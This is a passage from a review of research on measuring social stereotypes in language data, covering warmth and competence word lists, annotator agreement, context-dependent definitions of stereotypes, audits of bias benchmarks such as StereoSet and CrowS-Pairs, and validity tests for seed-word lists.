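The split-half figures allow a rough estimate of how much individual annotators agreed. Each half contained only about four sociability ratings or six trust ratings per word, too few for averaging to hide much disagreement. If annotators are assumed to be interchangeable, the figures imply a reliability of about .9 for a single sociability rating and .8 for a single trust rating, so people probably agreed about most words on the list. They have agreed less on other questions about words. For an earlier emotion list, Mohammad and Turney (2013), in *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon*, reported agreement beyond chance of .62 on whether a word is negative and .45 on whether it is positive.

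Even a high overall correlation is weak evidence that any particular word's score is right, because correlations across thousands of words depend heavily on clear cases such as "consoler", with a sociability score of 3, and "stalker", with −3. Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023), in *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, studied ratings of how concrete or abstract words are, with 25 ratings per word. People agreed about the words at the ends of the scale and disagreed much more about those in the middle.

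This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a word's average rating can reach the end of a scale only if everyone chooses that end. An average near the middle can mean either that everyone finds the word neutral or that people are split. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, gives examples from ratings of how pleasant words are, on a scale from 1 to 9 with 5 as neutral. "Sushi" averages 6.25 and "gym" 5.84, which looks nearly neutral. But their standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings spread around the average, are 2.77 and 2.52, because some people feel strongly positive about the words and others strongly negative.

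Such splits may be common. *Non-arbitrary mappings between size and sound of English words* reports that 27% of the 5,553 English words in the Glasgow norms have size ratings with a standard deviation above 1.5 on a seven-point scale. A comparable count for warmth would show how many of the neutral words on Mohammad's list are neutral to most people.

The sentence dataset has the same problem. Ayesh and colleagues found 251 cases in which annotators were evenly divided between high and low, nearly half of them concerning competence. One of their methods of simplifying the scores labelled these cases neutral. Someone who sees only that label can't tell a post that expresses no view of the target from one that readers understand in opposite ways.

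Disagreement may also reflect lasting differences between people. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people rated scenarios on 17 dimensions used in research on emotion. The researchers split each person's scenarios into two random halves and compared how that person departed from the group's average in each. The two patterns correlated at .66, and removing each person's general tendency to rate high or low did not change the correlation. If people differ as consistently in how they read remarks about groups, averaging their ratings discards real information. Perspectivism, the view that researchers should keep disagreement in the data, starts from this idea.

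### Why sentences divide people more than words

Words of Warmth has more ratings per item than the sentence dataset. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this could account for about half of the difference in split-half reliability for trust and about a quarter for sociability. Much of the rest is probably because single words are easier to rate consistently than sentences. An annotator who sees "kind" on its own needs only to recall what the word usually suggests, without interpreting a speaker's tone or working out whether the target is the person described. The instruction to consider a word's main sense removes another source of disagreement.

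Annotators who rated sentences had to settle these matters for themselves. In one example from the guidelines, a man praises his wife as caring and hard-working, and the target is women in general. The suggested score is +3 on all three dimensions, but a reader could reasonably say that the post is about one woman. Another example compares a cat's stubbornness to Trump's. The suggested score for competence is −1, with a note that 0 may be just as appropriate. When two scores are acceptable under the guidelines, disagreement between annotators isn't necessarily a mistake.

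Agreement also seems to depend on how researchers ask. For *Emotion Intensities in Tweets* (2017), people saw four posts at a time and picked those that expressed the most and least of an emotion. Split-half reliability for fear, joy and sadness was between .84 and .88, well above the figures for warmth and competence. Deas and McKeown had four researchers compare pairs of messages and say which was warmer or more competent, and by how much. Alpha across 60 pairs was .71, or .78 counting only which message they chose.

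These results show that people can judge whole texts fairly consistently, but the comparison with Ayesh and colleagues is imperfect. Fear and joy may be easier to recognise than competence. Deas and McKeown used messages that a language model had written to display a given trait, and each pair contrasted a high example with a low one. The sentence dataset uses posts from real political arguments, many of them sarcastic or only indirectly about the target. A fair test would ask people both kinds of question about the same posts.

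### A rated list is still a fixed list

Defenders of older dictionaries can reply that ratings don't solve the problem they were meant to solve. A program that uses Mohammad's published list gives new text a pre-computed label without anyone rating that text, just as a program that uses the Nicolas dictionaries does, although Mohammad's scores have a better claim to represent what speakers think of each word. Mohammad accepts much of this criticism. The paper describes the entries as "largely fixed" and tied to the time of their creation, and it warns users against judging single sentences by their words.

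New versions can correct some of this, but they need new ratings. On the list's home page, *The NRC Words or Warmth (WoW) Lexicon* (2025), Mohammad announced a second version for 2026. It increases the number of phrases from about 5,000 to about 16,000 and keeps the number of single words at about 26,000. Phrases help because they give a little context, but the announcement doesn't mention new ratings for the existing words.

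Sentence ratings are also fixed, but each applies only to the sentence its raters read. The problem returns when someone trains a model on these ratings and uses it to label other posts, because the model then replaces the annotators. Neither word ratings nor sentence ratings measure a stereotype directly. A word rating records what people associate with the word, while a sentence rating records what one author seems to think of the target. Showing that a belief about the group is widely shared requires a survey or evidence from many authors.

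## The case that a stereotype has no label outside its context

A survey can show that a belief about a group is widely shared, but only among the people it covers and at the time it takes place. Some researchers conclude that neither a word list nor a panel of raters can label a word or sentence a stereotype in itself. On their view, a stereotype is a relation between a target group, an attribute, the people who hold the belief and the situation they hold it in. The adjective "greedy" becomes part of a stereotype only when some people believe it of a group, and a rater who sees only the word has to guess who those people are and which group they have in mind.

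### The parts of a stereotype

Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of this relation in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*. They object that NLP datasets often reduce a stereotype to a pair, such as (Mexican, lazy), and propose recording five components.

The target group is the group the belief is about, and its record includes whether society has historically marginalised it. The attribute is the trait that people ascribe to the group, recorded with its offensiveness and, where they apply, its warmth and competence. The association between the two has its own properties, including offensiveness. "Bossy" is only slightly offensive as a word but can be highly offensive as a belief about women, because it concerns how they behave at work. The perceiver is the group that holds the belief. The context includes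 the period, the society and the dataset or other source in which the belief appears.

In this scheme, word scores fill in only part of one component, the attribute, and some attributes have no such score. When the researchers entered examples from existing datasets, they left warmth and competence blank for the belief that Brahmins are vegetarians, because it concerns a religious practice.

The components also affect each other. Christians are a minority in India and may count as marginalised there, but not in the United States, so the same belief about them could need different treatment in the two countries.

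### One attribute, two groups of perceivers

The dataset *SeeGULL* (2023) shows how a label can depend on the perceiver. Language models generated candidate pairs of a nationality and an attribute. Three raters living in the nationality's region then said whether they knew of a commonly held opinion linking the two. Three raters who lived in North America but identified with a group from that region answered the same question. The table applies the five components to one of the pairs.

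| Component | North America | South Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Target group | Indians, a minority | Indians, the largest nationality |
| Attribute | "Smell bad", rated 2.6 for offensiveness on a scale from −1 to 4 | The same words, but nobody there rated their offensiveness |
| Association | A stereotype according to 3 of 3 raters | A stereotype according to 0 of 3 raters |
| Perceiver | People in North America, as raters of South Asian identity report them | No perceiving group found |
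| Context | North America, early 2020s | South Asia, early 2020s |

The pattern was reversed for "greedy" as a description of Japanese people. Two of three raters in East Asia recognised it as a stereotype, but none of those in North America did. A word list gives "greedy" the same score in both places.

Three raters on each side are too few to settle any single pair, and chance alone would produce some differences. The East Asian raters may not have lived in Japan, so they may have been reporting what people in neighbouring countries think. Across the regions compared, at least 10% of the stereotypes were known only outside the region, counting a stereotype as known if two of three raters reported it.

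Language models also respond to the stated context. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) kept StereoSet's answer options fixed and varied the country, year, tone and observer in the prompt. The models had to choose the option that "most people would consider typical". Four of the six models in the most detailed test chose the stereotype significantly more often when the prompt was set in 1990 than in 2030, by up to 9 percentage points. Describing the observer as "someone unlike you" instead of "someone like you" raised the rate of stereotyped choices by up to 13 points.

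The researchers treat these shifts as a sign that bias scores are unstable. But if people's views of what is typical change over time, a model that gives different answers for different years may be answering correctly. The study can't show which is happening, because it tested models' responses to English prompts and did not survey anyone.

### Objections to the labels themselves

Devinney (2025), in *Power(ful) Associations*, an opinion paper for a workshop on gender bias in NLP (GeBNLP), objects to four habits in this research.

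A binary label requires a line between stereotypes and acceptable associations. In 2016, researchers drew such a line on a chart of word embeddings, with "gender neutral" words above it and "gender specific" ones below. Devinney asks why the line should go there, and whether everyone would put it in the same place. Calling an association factual doesn't settle where the line belongs. A mother is a female parent by definition, but adoptive mothers did not give birth to their children.

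Devinney also rejects the idea of an "anti-stereotype". One StereoSet item reads "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with "soft" as the stereotype and "determined" as the anti-stereotype. Devinney argues that "determined" belongs to another stereotype, the "girl-boss" who must meet impossibly high standards, and that the word suggests girls need determination because they lack boys' natural ability. Softness is also a stereotype mainly of white and East Asian women, while Black women are more often stereotyped as strong or angry. Describing a Black woman as soft could therefore contradict a stereotype, even though "soft" is labelled as the stereotype in this item.

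Universal claims about stereotypes are also open to objection, because a stereotype that harms a group overall may still feel empowering to some of its members. People within a group also disagree about who may reclaim a slur, and software that doesn't account for this can exclude the people it is supposed to protect.

The last objection is to relying on metrics, because a score may improve when a bias has been hidden rather than removed. Devinney cites earlier findings that debiased word embeddings kept much of their bias, and that language models trained to avoid openly racist statements still showed covert racism.

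More recently, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Those with a stronger preference for anti-stereotypes tended to have a weaker preference for sentences that made sense in context. The sentence that made sense was also the stereotypical one, so the models may have been avoiding stereotypes rather than ignoring the context. Even so, some of the models that scored best on one measure did not favour the sentence that made sense.

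Devinney credits Fraser and colleagues with a more nuanced treatment of anti-stereotypes, but argues that the Stereotype Content Model they used leaves out power. The model describes beliefs about a group in terms of warmth and competence, but doesn't cover who values those qualities, or in whom.

The reading of "determined" is Devinney's own, and the paper does not test how many readers share it. It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the argument if the opposite of any stereotype can be a deeper stereotype. The weaker claim that an opposite word can still carry a stereotype is easier to check.

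### An audit of the test pairs

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, checked sentence pairs from four tests: StereoSet, WinoBias, CrowS-Pairs and Winogender. For CrowS-Pairs, crowd workers wrote sentences about a disadvantaged group and then swapped in an advantaged one. Winogender is a smaller test of pronouns and occupations. Four of the researchers looked for faults in all 120 Winogender pairs and in samples of 100 pairs from each of the other tests.

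| Test | No faults | No faults, or only basic errors |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, sentences following a context | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, pairs solvable from grammar | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, pairs needing world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Basic errors include spelling mistakes and a change of topic between the two sentences. Fixing them would have made few of the faulty pairs usable, so most of the faults were more fundamental than poor editing.

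One common fault, found in about 39% of StereoSet's single-sentence pairs, was comparing groups or attributes of different kinds. For example, one pair described a CEO from Eritrea as either "unemotional" or "dirty". Another fault, found in about 33% of the CrowS-Pairs sample, was a swap that left the sentence no less stereotypical. In one of the audit's examples, fathers who are "dictators in their families" are Asian in one sentence and Indian in the other, and both are stereotypes. An experienced in-house editor made these counts, which the researchers think are probably underestimates.

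Some pairs also left out the comparison that makes a belief harmful. A test that contrasts "The mother was caring" with "The mother was mean" shows whether a model links mothers with care. The more damaging belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, but the test doesn't include fathers.

Human review had not prevented these problems. Every StereoSet item had passed a check by crowd workers, including one classed as racial that begins with someone saying they like Norwegian salmon. The workers could agree about how two sentences differed even when neither expressed a stereotype.

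However, the audit doesn't show that labelling is impossible. Blodgett and colleagues asked only whether each test clearly defined a stereotype, and didn't require any particular definition.

### Mentioning a belief and promoting it

A sentence can contain a group and a stereotyped attribute without saying that the group has the attribute. Davani, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *GeniL*, illustrate this with three short examples:

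- "My French friends think I am rude" makes no generalisation about French people.
- "People think the French are very rude" mentions a generalisation without endorsing it.
- "As French they must be rude" promotes the generalisation.

A program that looks up "rude" gives all three sentences the same score, but a company that filters a chatbot's answers may want to block the third and allow the second, which could come from a discussion of prejudice.

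To find out how common each type is, the researchers took group-attribute pairs from a multilingual version of SeeGULL and searched web text for sentences containing both terms. Three annotators labelled each of more than 50,000 sentences in nine languages. On average, only 5.9% of the sentences generalised about a group, ranging from 1.9% in Hindi to 8.7% in Bengali. Even among sentences containing pairs that raters had recognised as stereotypes, 6.5% did.

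On average, 63% of the sentences that did generalise promoted the belief, and the rest only mentioned it. The share that promoted it was 79% in English and 45% in Arabic.

Counting sentences that contain both words would therefore greatly overstate how often web text stereotypes people. The error also differed between groups, so scaling every count down by the same factor would not correct it. The problem is probably smaller when researchers ask people or models to describe a group directly, since most answers are then meant as generalisations.

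These results support the claim that context matters, but they also show that people can label sentences in context. Agreement beyond chance on the labels ranged from .44 in Arabic to .87 in English. The annotators judged only what each sentence did, not whether society at large holds the belief. The method also misses generalisations spread over two sentences, such as "I met a French man at the train station. Of course, he was rude!"

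### The reply: state a definition and test it

To compare how much two models stereotype people, an evaluator has to count something, which requires some kind of label. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that disagreement about a concept is no reason to avoid measuring it, since social scientists have measured ideology and democracy for decades. Several contributors to the paper, including Blodgett, had also worked on the 2021 audit.

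They propose that researchers first narrow the concept to an explicit definition, then build a measuring tool that follows it, and then test the results. To measure text that demeans people, for example, researchers might choose particular groups and count specific patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, then ask members of those groups what is missing and check that the tool isn't simply detecting hostile language. They argue that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs went almost straight from a general definition to a test, which left crowd workers to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

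Newer tests state their limits more clearly, so users can choose one whose definition of a stereotype suits their purpose. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which covers Spanish and Catalan, counts only negative beliefs as stereotypes. *WarBias* (2026), a bilingual test about veterans and people displaced within their own country, also includes seemingly positive beliefs and claims about how people should behave, such as that they "must always remain unbreakable". The belief that all women are nurturing would probably not count under the first definition, but would under one like the second.

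WarBias also avoids some of the problems with anti-stereotypes. Its contrasting sentences usually explain an outcome by one person's circumstances, rather than praising the group or denying the stereotype. According to the WarBias paper, the test doesn't estimate how many people hold a stereotype.

This reply answers the claim that no label is possible, but it accepts much of the argument that labels depend on context. Wallach and colleagues say that researchers must check a tool again whenever they use it in a new setting. A published word list is convenient largely because people reuse it without this check.

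### What would replace the lists

Supporters of the relational view would replace a list of scored words with records of who believes what about whom, and where. Davani and colleagues suggest a spreadsheet for small projects and a knowledge graph, a database built around the links between its entries, for larger ones. A user could look up, for example, only the offensive stereotypes about marginalised groups that people in one region recognise. Such records could draw on psychological surveys, crowd workers and resources made with the communities concerned. People must maintain these records, however, and the researchers accept that any model of context is "inevitably incomplete", and their framework does not yet cover sarcasm.

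Another option is to label what a sentence does. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) define stereotyping as presenting the members of a group as similar to each other and different from outsiders, in a way that makes some trait a sign of truly belonging. They list typical patterns, such as saying what a group is or should be like. They class the remark that a group is "so brave in the face of so much adversity" as demeaning, because it reduces people to one flattering trait, whereas a word list would probably label "brave" as favourable to the group. They offer the scheme as a basis for measurement and have not yet turned it into a tested tool.

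Researchers can also break the judgement into smaller questions. The language model prompt in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) contains a definition of a stereotype, followed by questions about whether the sentence names a social group and whether it expresses a belief or a fact. Belief and fact can be hard to separate. Davani and colleagues point out that Hindus do often pray in temples, but describing all Hindus as temple-goers can still be a stereotype.

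Devinney's proposals concern how researchers work. They include reporting the annotators' backgrounds, keeping old test sets available and funding studies that re-examine them.

All of these methods need a person or a model to read the text, which makes them slower and more expensive than looking words up. The best classifier in *GeniL* scored about 58 out of 100 at finding generalisations, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Random guessing would have scored about 6. The result for Bengali was only 18. The classifiers were built on models from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

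## Do list labels match what people judge?

Replacing word lists with slower methods makes sense only if the lists' labels often differ from people's own judgements. The makers of the Nicolas dictionaries had participants describe groups and then rate them, and found a modest link between the descriptions and the ratings. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2024), in *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?*, made a similar comparison with several kinds of text, including posts by people who had not been asked for a stereotype.

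### Ten occupations and four kinds of text

The human ratings came from a survey that Nicolas, Bai and Fiske reported in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*. In the survey, 400 online workers in the United States each saw six of 43 social groups. They wrote six short descriptions of each group, then rated from 1 to 5 how society views it. Two items measured each of six dimensions: sociability, morality, ability, assertiveness, status (wealth and standing) and beliefs (from liberal to conservative).

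Fraser and colleagues used the ten groups that appeared in every source they compared: accountants, bankers, CEOs, engineers, farmers, lawyers, nurses, politicians, scientists and teachers. On average, 57 people had rated each occupation. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and compared them with four kinds of text.

| Text | Who wrote it | Average amount per occupation |
|---|---|---|
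| Short descriptions | The survey respondents, before they gave their ratings | About 340 |
| StereoSet sentences | US crowd workers asked for stereotypes | 55 |
| ChatGPT sentences | GPT-3.5 in September 2023, asked how North Americans see the group | 81 |
| Twitter posts | Users in the US and Canada in 2022 | 2,830 |

To score the text, a program used a model to embed each whole sentence, then projected the embedding onto axes built from two adjectives per pole, such as "friendly" and "sociable" at the high end of sociability. It first replaced the occupation's name with "these people", so that the model's associations with a word like "nurse" would not affect the score. The researchers counted words from the Nicolas dictionaries only for the short descriptions, where the counts matched the ratings less well than the model's scores did, except on assertiveness.

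For each dimension, the researchers ranked the occupations by rating and by text score, then compared the two orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are the same and −1 when they are reversed. For morality and status, the correlations were above .5 for every kind of text. For sociability, the correlation was .56 for ChatGPT's sentences, .43 for StereoSet's, and negative for Twitter posts. Agreement on beliefs was only moderate, partly because people seldom mention them. About 5% of the survey's short descriptions concerned a group's beliefs.

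The way the researchers selected Twitter posts explains the negative result. To find statements about lasting traits, they kept only posts with an adjective after phrases such as "nurses are", but adjectives also describe moods. Posts from the pandemic such as "Nurses are frustrated and tired" lowered the score for nurses, the occupation that people rated most sociable. Sarcastic posts such as "Accountants are super fun haha" probably raised other scores.

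Mohammad encountered a similar problem with an actual word list. He scored North American posts from 2015 to 2021 by subtracting the percentage of low-competence words from the percentage of high-competence words. Posts that mentioned doctors scored lower than posts that mentioned nurses, even though "doctor" is itself a high-competence word on the list. Mohammad suggests that people often mention doctors when they lack control over something, such as when they can't see one. If so, the score reflects the writers' situation rather than their opinion of doctors.

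### How much ten groups can show

A correlation of .56 sounds moderate, but ten groups are too few to estimate it with any precision. The usual way to find the margin of error starts by converting the correlation *r* to another scale:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = .56, Fisher's z is .63. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), which is .38 for ten groups. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to r gives a 95% interval from about −.11 to .88, so the result is compatible with both no relationship and a very close one. The interval for StereoSet's .43 runs from −.27 to .83, so the study can't show that ChatGPT's sentences matched the ratings better than the crowd workers' did.

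If text had been available for all 43 groups in the survey, a correlation of .56 would have had a much narrower interval, from .31 to .74.

Six of the ten occupations also had sociability ratings within .15 of each other, from accountants at .02 to politicians at .17. That is 0.3 points on the original five-point scale, so small rating errors could easily change their order. All ten groups were occupations, so the results may not apply to ethnic or religious groups.

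### Why farmers did not fit

The short descriptions should have matched the ratings best, because the same people supplied both. They generally did match well, but for assertiveness the correlation was only .53. Farmers had the lowest rating of the ten occupations and the second-highest text score. The formula for a rank correlation shows how much this one group matters:

correlation = 1 − 6 × D / (n × (n² − 1))

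Here *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each occupation's two ranks. With ten occupations, a correlation of .53 means that *D* is 78. Farmers rank tenth in one order and second in the other, so they contribute 8² = 64 of the 78. The correlation for the other nine occupations would be at least .95.

Fraser and colleagues think the raters took "assertive" to mean pushy or demanding. When describing farmers in their own words, many raters wrote "hard-working" or "strong", which the model counts towards assertiveness. Psychologists also use the term broadly, to cover ambition and the drive to achieve goals. The model's score for farmers may therefore match what the raters believed about them, and differ from their ratings only because of the word "assertive". If so, a researcher who saw only the correlation would wrongly conclude that the text misrepresented people's beliefs.

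All ten occupations have assertiveness ratings above the midpoint, from .23 for farmers to .64 for CEOs, so a plus or minus label would have counted all ten as high and hidden the problem.

### A disputed finding about the expanded list

In *Words of Warmth*, Mohammad makes the stronger criticism that the Nicolas list, once expanded automatically, "was not effective in capturing" warmth and competence, and cites the ten-occupation study as the source. Neither the study nor its appendices report this. The closest evidence is word counting's weaker performance on the short descriptions, and the researchers do not specify whether they counted words from the hand-picked list or the expanded one.

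The expanded list's earlier agreement with the projection model of Fraser and colleagues also does not show whether expansion makes the labels worse, because both start from the same seed words. To find out, researchers would need to score the same texts with and without the expansion and compare each set of scores with human ratings.

### What people meant by their own words

Another way to test the labels is to ask people what they meant. In a further survey, Nicolas and colleagues had 402 workers give three short descriptions of each of six groups from a pool of 87. The workers then saw their answers again and chose the category that best fitted what they had meant. The options were the high and low ends of each of the six dimensions, and "No match".

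The table compares their choices with dictionary labels. The dictionary figures for the six dimensions are ranges from two earlier surveys. Nicolas and colleagues report that the new survey's dictionary results followed the same pattern.

| Category | Share of answers, labelled by dictionaries | Share of answers, labelled by their writers |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 15–19% | 8% |
| Sociability | 12–16% | 15% |
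| Ability | 16–18% | 20% |
| Assertiveness | 13–14% | 11% |
| Status | 9–11% | 11% |
| Beliefs | 4–7% | 12% |
| No match | 13–15% | 23% |

"No match" was the most common choice, although its lead over ability was not statistically significant. The dictionaries also covered topics that the workers could not choose, such as health and appearance, so the two "No match" figures are not equivalent.

The dictionary labels differed more from the answer writers' own labels on morality than on any other dimension. Morality was one of the most frequent topics according to the dictionaries and the least frequent according to the writers. The two methods also differed on direction, which runs from −1 (every answer at the low end) to 1 (every answer at the high end). In the earlier surveys, morality answers averaged −.21 and −.27 with the dictionaries. The writers' own labels averaged −.03, close to an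 even balance.

One possible cause is that the morality dictionary has many more low words than high ones. The categories may also have been too narrow. Workers could choose "Trustworthy/Honest" or "Untrustworthy/Immoral", while the dictionary also counts words such as "greedy". Someone who calls a group greedy may not be thinking about honesty. Workers also had to choose one category, whereas a dictionary program can put the same word in several.

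Nicolas and colleagues see the gap as a sign that fixed choices change how people respond, and they note that dictionary labels are easier to reproduce. Both points are reasonable, but a reproducible label can still be wrong. When the aim is to record what a speaker meant, the speaker's own answer is better evidence than a dictionary entry, as long as the choices cover what the speaker wanted to say.

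### Beliefs that the scores missed

More than 36% of the "No match" answers were words that the dictionaries assigned to topics such as appearance or deviance (being different from most people), which were not among the six dimensions workers could choose. The rest were either missing from the dictionaries or had a dictionary label that the writer had not chosen.

Fraser and colleagues looked for such beliefs in their four kinds of text by using a program to group similar sentences into topics. They found the beliefs that nurses are women, that scientists are men and that engineers are "nerds". In StereoSet and on Twitter, they also found the belief that bankers are Jewish. None of these beliefs fits any of the six dimensions, and the researchers consider many of them more harmful than those the scores captured. In surveys, people rate bankers as wealthy, fairly able and somewhat immoral,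 so an audit based only on such scores would miss the antisemitic belief.

The researchers also note that neither the survey ratings nor ChatGPT's sentences clearly expressed extremely negative stereotypes. An auditor who relies on people or models that avoid offensive statements may therefore miss the beliefs that most need attention.

Even when a belief fits a dimension, the score can combine different ideas. Politicians and nurses may both be rated positively for sociability, politicians because people find them charismatic and nurses because people think they care about others. Teachers score high for morality both in StereoSet, where the score reflected kindness, and in ChatGPT's sentences, where it reflected strictness.

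Ratings can also reveal beliefs that people rarely write down. Farmers had the highest rating for conservative beliefs, at .63, but Fraser and colleagues note that people tend not to say this on social media. They therefore recommend using ratings and text together.

### Direction and representativeness

A label that records only direction, high or low, leaves out representativeness, or how much the dimension matters in what people think of the group. When people describe a group in single words, a researcher can calculate both:

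direction = (high words − low words) / (high words + low words)

representativeness = (high words + low words) / all words

Suppose people describe nurses as "caring", "kind", "friendly", "helpful", "skilled" and "tired", and doctors as "smart", "skilled", "confident", "educated", "caring" and "rich". Every word about warmth or competence is at the high end, so both groups have a direction of 1 on both dimensions. But four of the six words for nurses are about warmth and one is about competence, while for doctors it is the other way round. This invented example follows the pattern Nicolas and colleagues found for the two professions.

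Representativeness affects how well a direction label predicts people's attitudes. Nicolas and colleagues used warmth and competence ratings to predict how positively people thought society viewed each group. The effect of the warmth rating was .34 when none of a person's three descriptions concerned warmth, and .43 when all three did. For competence, it rose from .18 to .32. The differences are modest, but they show that people may see two groups with the same label differently.

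For some groups, neither warmth nor competence comes readily to mind. People rated poor people among the lowest on both, but the two dimensions made up a smaller share of descriptions of poor people than of many other groups. Emotions, health and appearance came up more often. The label "cold and incompetent" may therefore match the ratings but summarize the stereotype poorly.

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, looked for the same distinction in two older models. They asked GPT-3.5 for 50 characteristics of each group. For SBERT, which turns sentences into embeddings, they took the words closest to each group's name. They then labelled the words with the Nicolas dictionaries.

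Direction explained only 3% to 6% of the variation in representativeness for group terms such as "engineers" and "Christians". For example, GPT-3.5 described engineers and musicians as almost equally competent, but used more competence words for engineers. When the researchers used surnames instead of group terms, direction explained 37% of the variation for warmth and 27% for competence in GPT-3.5.

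The surnames also showed a bias that direction does not capture. GPT-3.5's competence words scored .93 on direction for Hispanic surnames and .88 for white ones. This difference was not significant, so a method that corrects only direction would have had nothing to fix. But competence made up 31% of the words for Hispanic surnames and 43% of those for white ones.

Nicolas and Caliskan describe men and women as similar in the direction of warmth but different in its representativeness, although the difference in direction only just missed significance (p = .056) and was not much smaller than the difference in representativeness. Random errors in the labels would also reduce the overlap between the two measures, so a low figure such as 3% does not by itself prove that they are separate. Better evidence that they are separate comes from predicting people's attitudes towards the groups. For GPT-3.5,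 direction alone explained 17% of the variation in those attitudes. Adding representativeness raised this to 23%, and allowing the two to interact raised it to 32%.

### How the choice of seed words changes the result

Researchers who build an axis from seed words can get different results from different seeds. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 frequently cited works on measuring bias. Seven of those works reused lists from earlier research on bias, often for texts very different from those the lists were first made for.

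In one test, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a researcher asking whether book reviews portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. They trained word embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history books and biographies. They measured how similar the average embedding of a list of female words was to that of a list of unpleasant words. They repeated this with six published lists of female words. One list begins "woman, girl, she, mother", and another includes "lady", "nun" and "heroine".

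The six lists gave consistent scores for romance reviews but widely varying scores for history and biography. With some lists the two genres hardly differed, while with others one looked clearly more negative about women. The researcher's conclusion would therefore depend on which published list they happened to use.

Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well pairs of lists separate the two groups they are meant to represent. They built an axis from the difference between the two lists and ranked every word in the vocabulary along it. The score, called coherence, is the distance between the two lists' average ranks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows three pairs of published lists, tested on Wikipedia articles.

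| Groups | Some of the seed words | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | "sister, mother, aunt" and "brother, father, uncle" | .909 |
| Women and men | "countrywoman, sororal, witches" and "countryman, fraternal, wizards" | .375 |
| Black and white people | "harris, robinson, howard" and "harris, nelson, robinson" | .050 |

Coherence shows whether a bias score can be informative, but it does not measure bias itself. The first two pairs of lists are both meant to represent gender, but one separates women from men far better. The third pair comes from common surnames in US census data. Two of the names shown are in both lists, so a program cannot use them to tell the groups apart.

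Seed words can also produce the result a researcher is testing for. One published list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum". If the words for housework already refer to women, any text will appear to link the two. Another list defines ugliness with words such as "fat" and "wrinkled", so a text that merely mentions wrinkles would look biased against older people.

The order of the words can also matter, because some methods compare seeds in pairs, such as "he" with "she". When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the gender pairs, the single strong gender axis disappeared. But when they shuffled pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the new axis explained more of the variation than the original, so pairs that look sensible don't guarantee a better measure.

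### Tests to run before using a list

Measurement theory, the study of whether an instrument measures what it is meant to, offers several ways to test a word list. Each test applies to a particular use of the list, because a list that works on one-word descriptions may fail on social media posts.

A user can first report what share of the text contains a listed word, then read a sample of the text that doesn't. The sample matters because a coverage figure alone would not reveal the missed beliefs about bankers and nurses. It also helps to ask a few raters what they think each dimension means, which would probably have exposed the problem with "assertive".

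The next step is to compare the scores with human ratings of the same kind of text. Testing whether the scores put groups in the right order requires far more than ten groups. The survey by Nicolas and colleagues suggests that about 40 is feasible.

Scores should also match ratings of their own dimension better than ratings of other dimensions. Psychologists call these two requirements convergent and discriminant validity. Nicolas and Caliskan ran a test of this kind, comparing the direction of the words models gave for each group with that of the words people gave.

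| Score from the model | Correlation with people's warmth score | Correlation with people's competence score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, warmth | .35 | .16 |
| GPT-3.5, competence | .19 | .50 |
| SBERT, warmth | .12 | .10 |
| SBERT, competence | .10 | .18 |

GPT-3.5 did reasonably well, but SBERT's warmth score correlated weakly with people's warmth scores, and about as weakly with their competence scores. The test is a limited check on the dictionaries because the researchers used them to label both the models' words and the people's. If a dictionary gives a word the wrong sign, the error appears in both sets of scores and can increase the correlation. Testing the dictionaries requires ratings that do not depend on them.

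A warmth score should also measure more than whether words are pleasant. In the first survey by Nicolas and colleagues, direction correlated above .73 with general positivity for sociability, morality, ability and status. Some overlap is natural because friendliness is a positive trait. But a separate warmth list adds little if an ordinary list of positive and negative words predicts warmth ratings equally well.

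Another way to check a list is to score posts about groups with well-established stereotypes. Mohammad's scores for posts about elderly people show high warmth and low competence, as in US surveys, but the scores for posts about doctors do not match the usual view of doctors. A user who finds such a mismatch should read some of the posts before drawing conclusions about groups whose stereotypes are less well known.

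Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where a seed list came from, examining the words by hand and comparing the results with those from alternative lists. A researcher measuring warmth could use the hand-picked Nicolas seeds, the expanded dictionaries and Mohammad's ratings in turn. If the ranking of the groups changes from one list to another, the difference between them is not a secure finding about the text.

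For fairness research, whether a list's errors differ between groups matters more than how large they are. A list that underestimates everyone's warmth by the same amount still ranks groups correctly, but if it underestimates only nurses' warmth, it can rank nurses too low. A researcher can check for this by putting the list's scores and the human ratings on the same scale, subtracting the human rating from the list's score for each text, and comparing the average difference across groups.

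Newer work provides material for these tests but has not yet combined it. Mohammad's 2025 paper gives examples of the list's use but does not compare the resulting scores with ratings of whole texts. Ayesh and colleagues published such ratings in 2026, but they tested trained classifiers and language models, not published word lists. Running the lists on their dataset would be a direct test that takes little effort, although for groups with small samples it could detect only large errors.

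## Do the labels go out of date?

A list that matches people's ratings this year may not match them in ten years. That depends on what changes in that time, which could be what words convey, how people see a group, or which groups and words people talk about.

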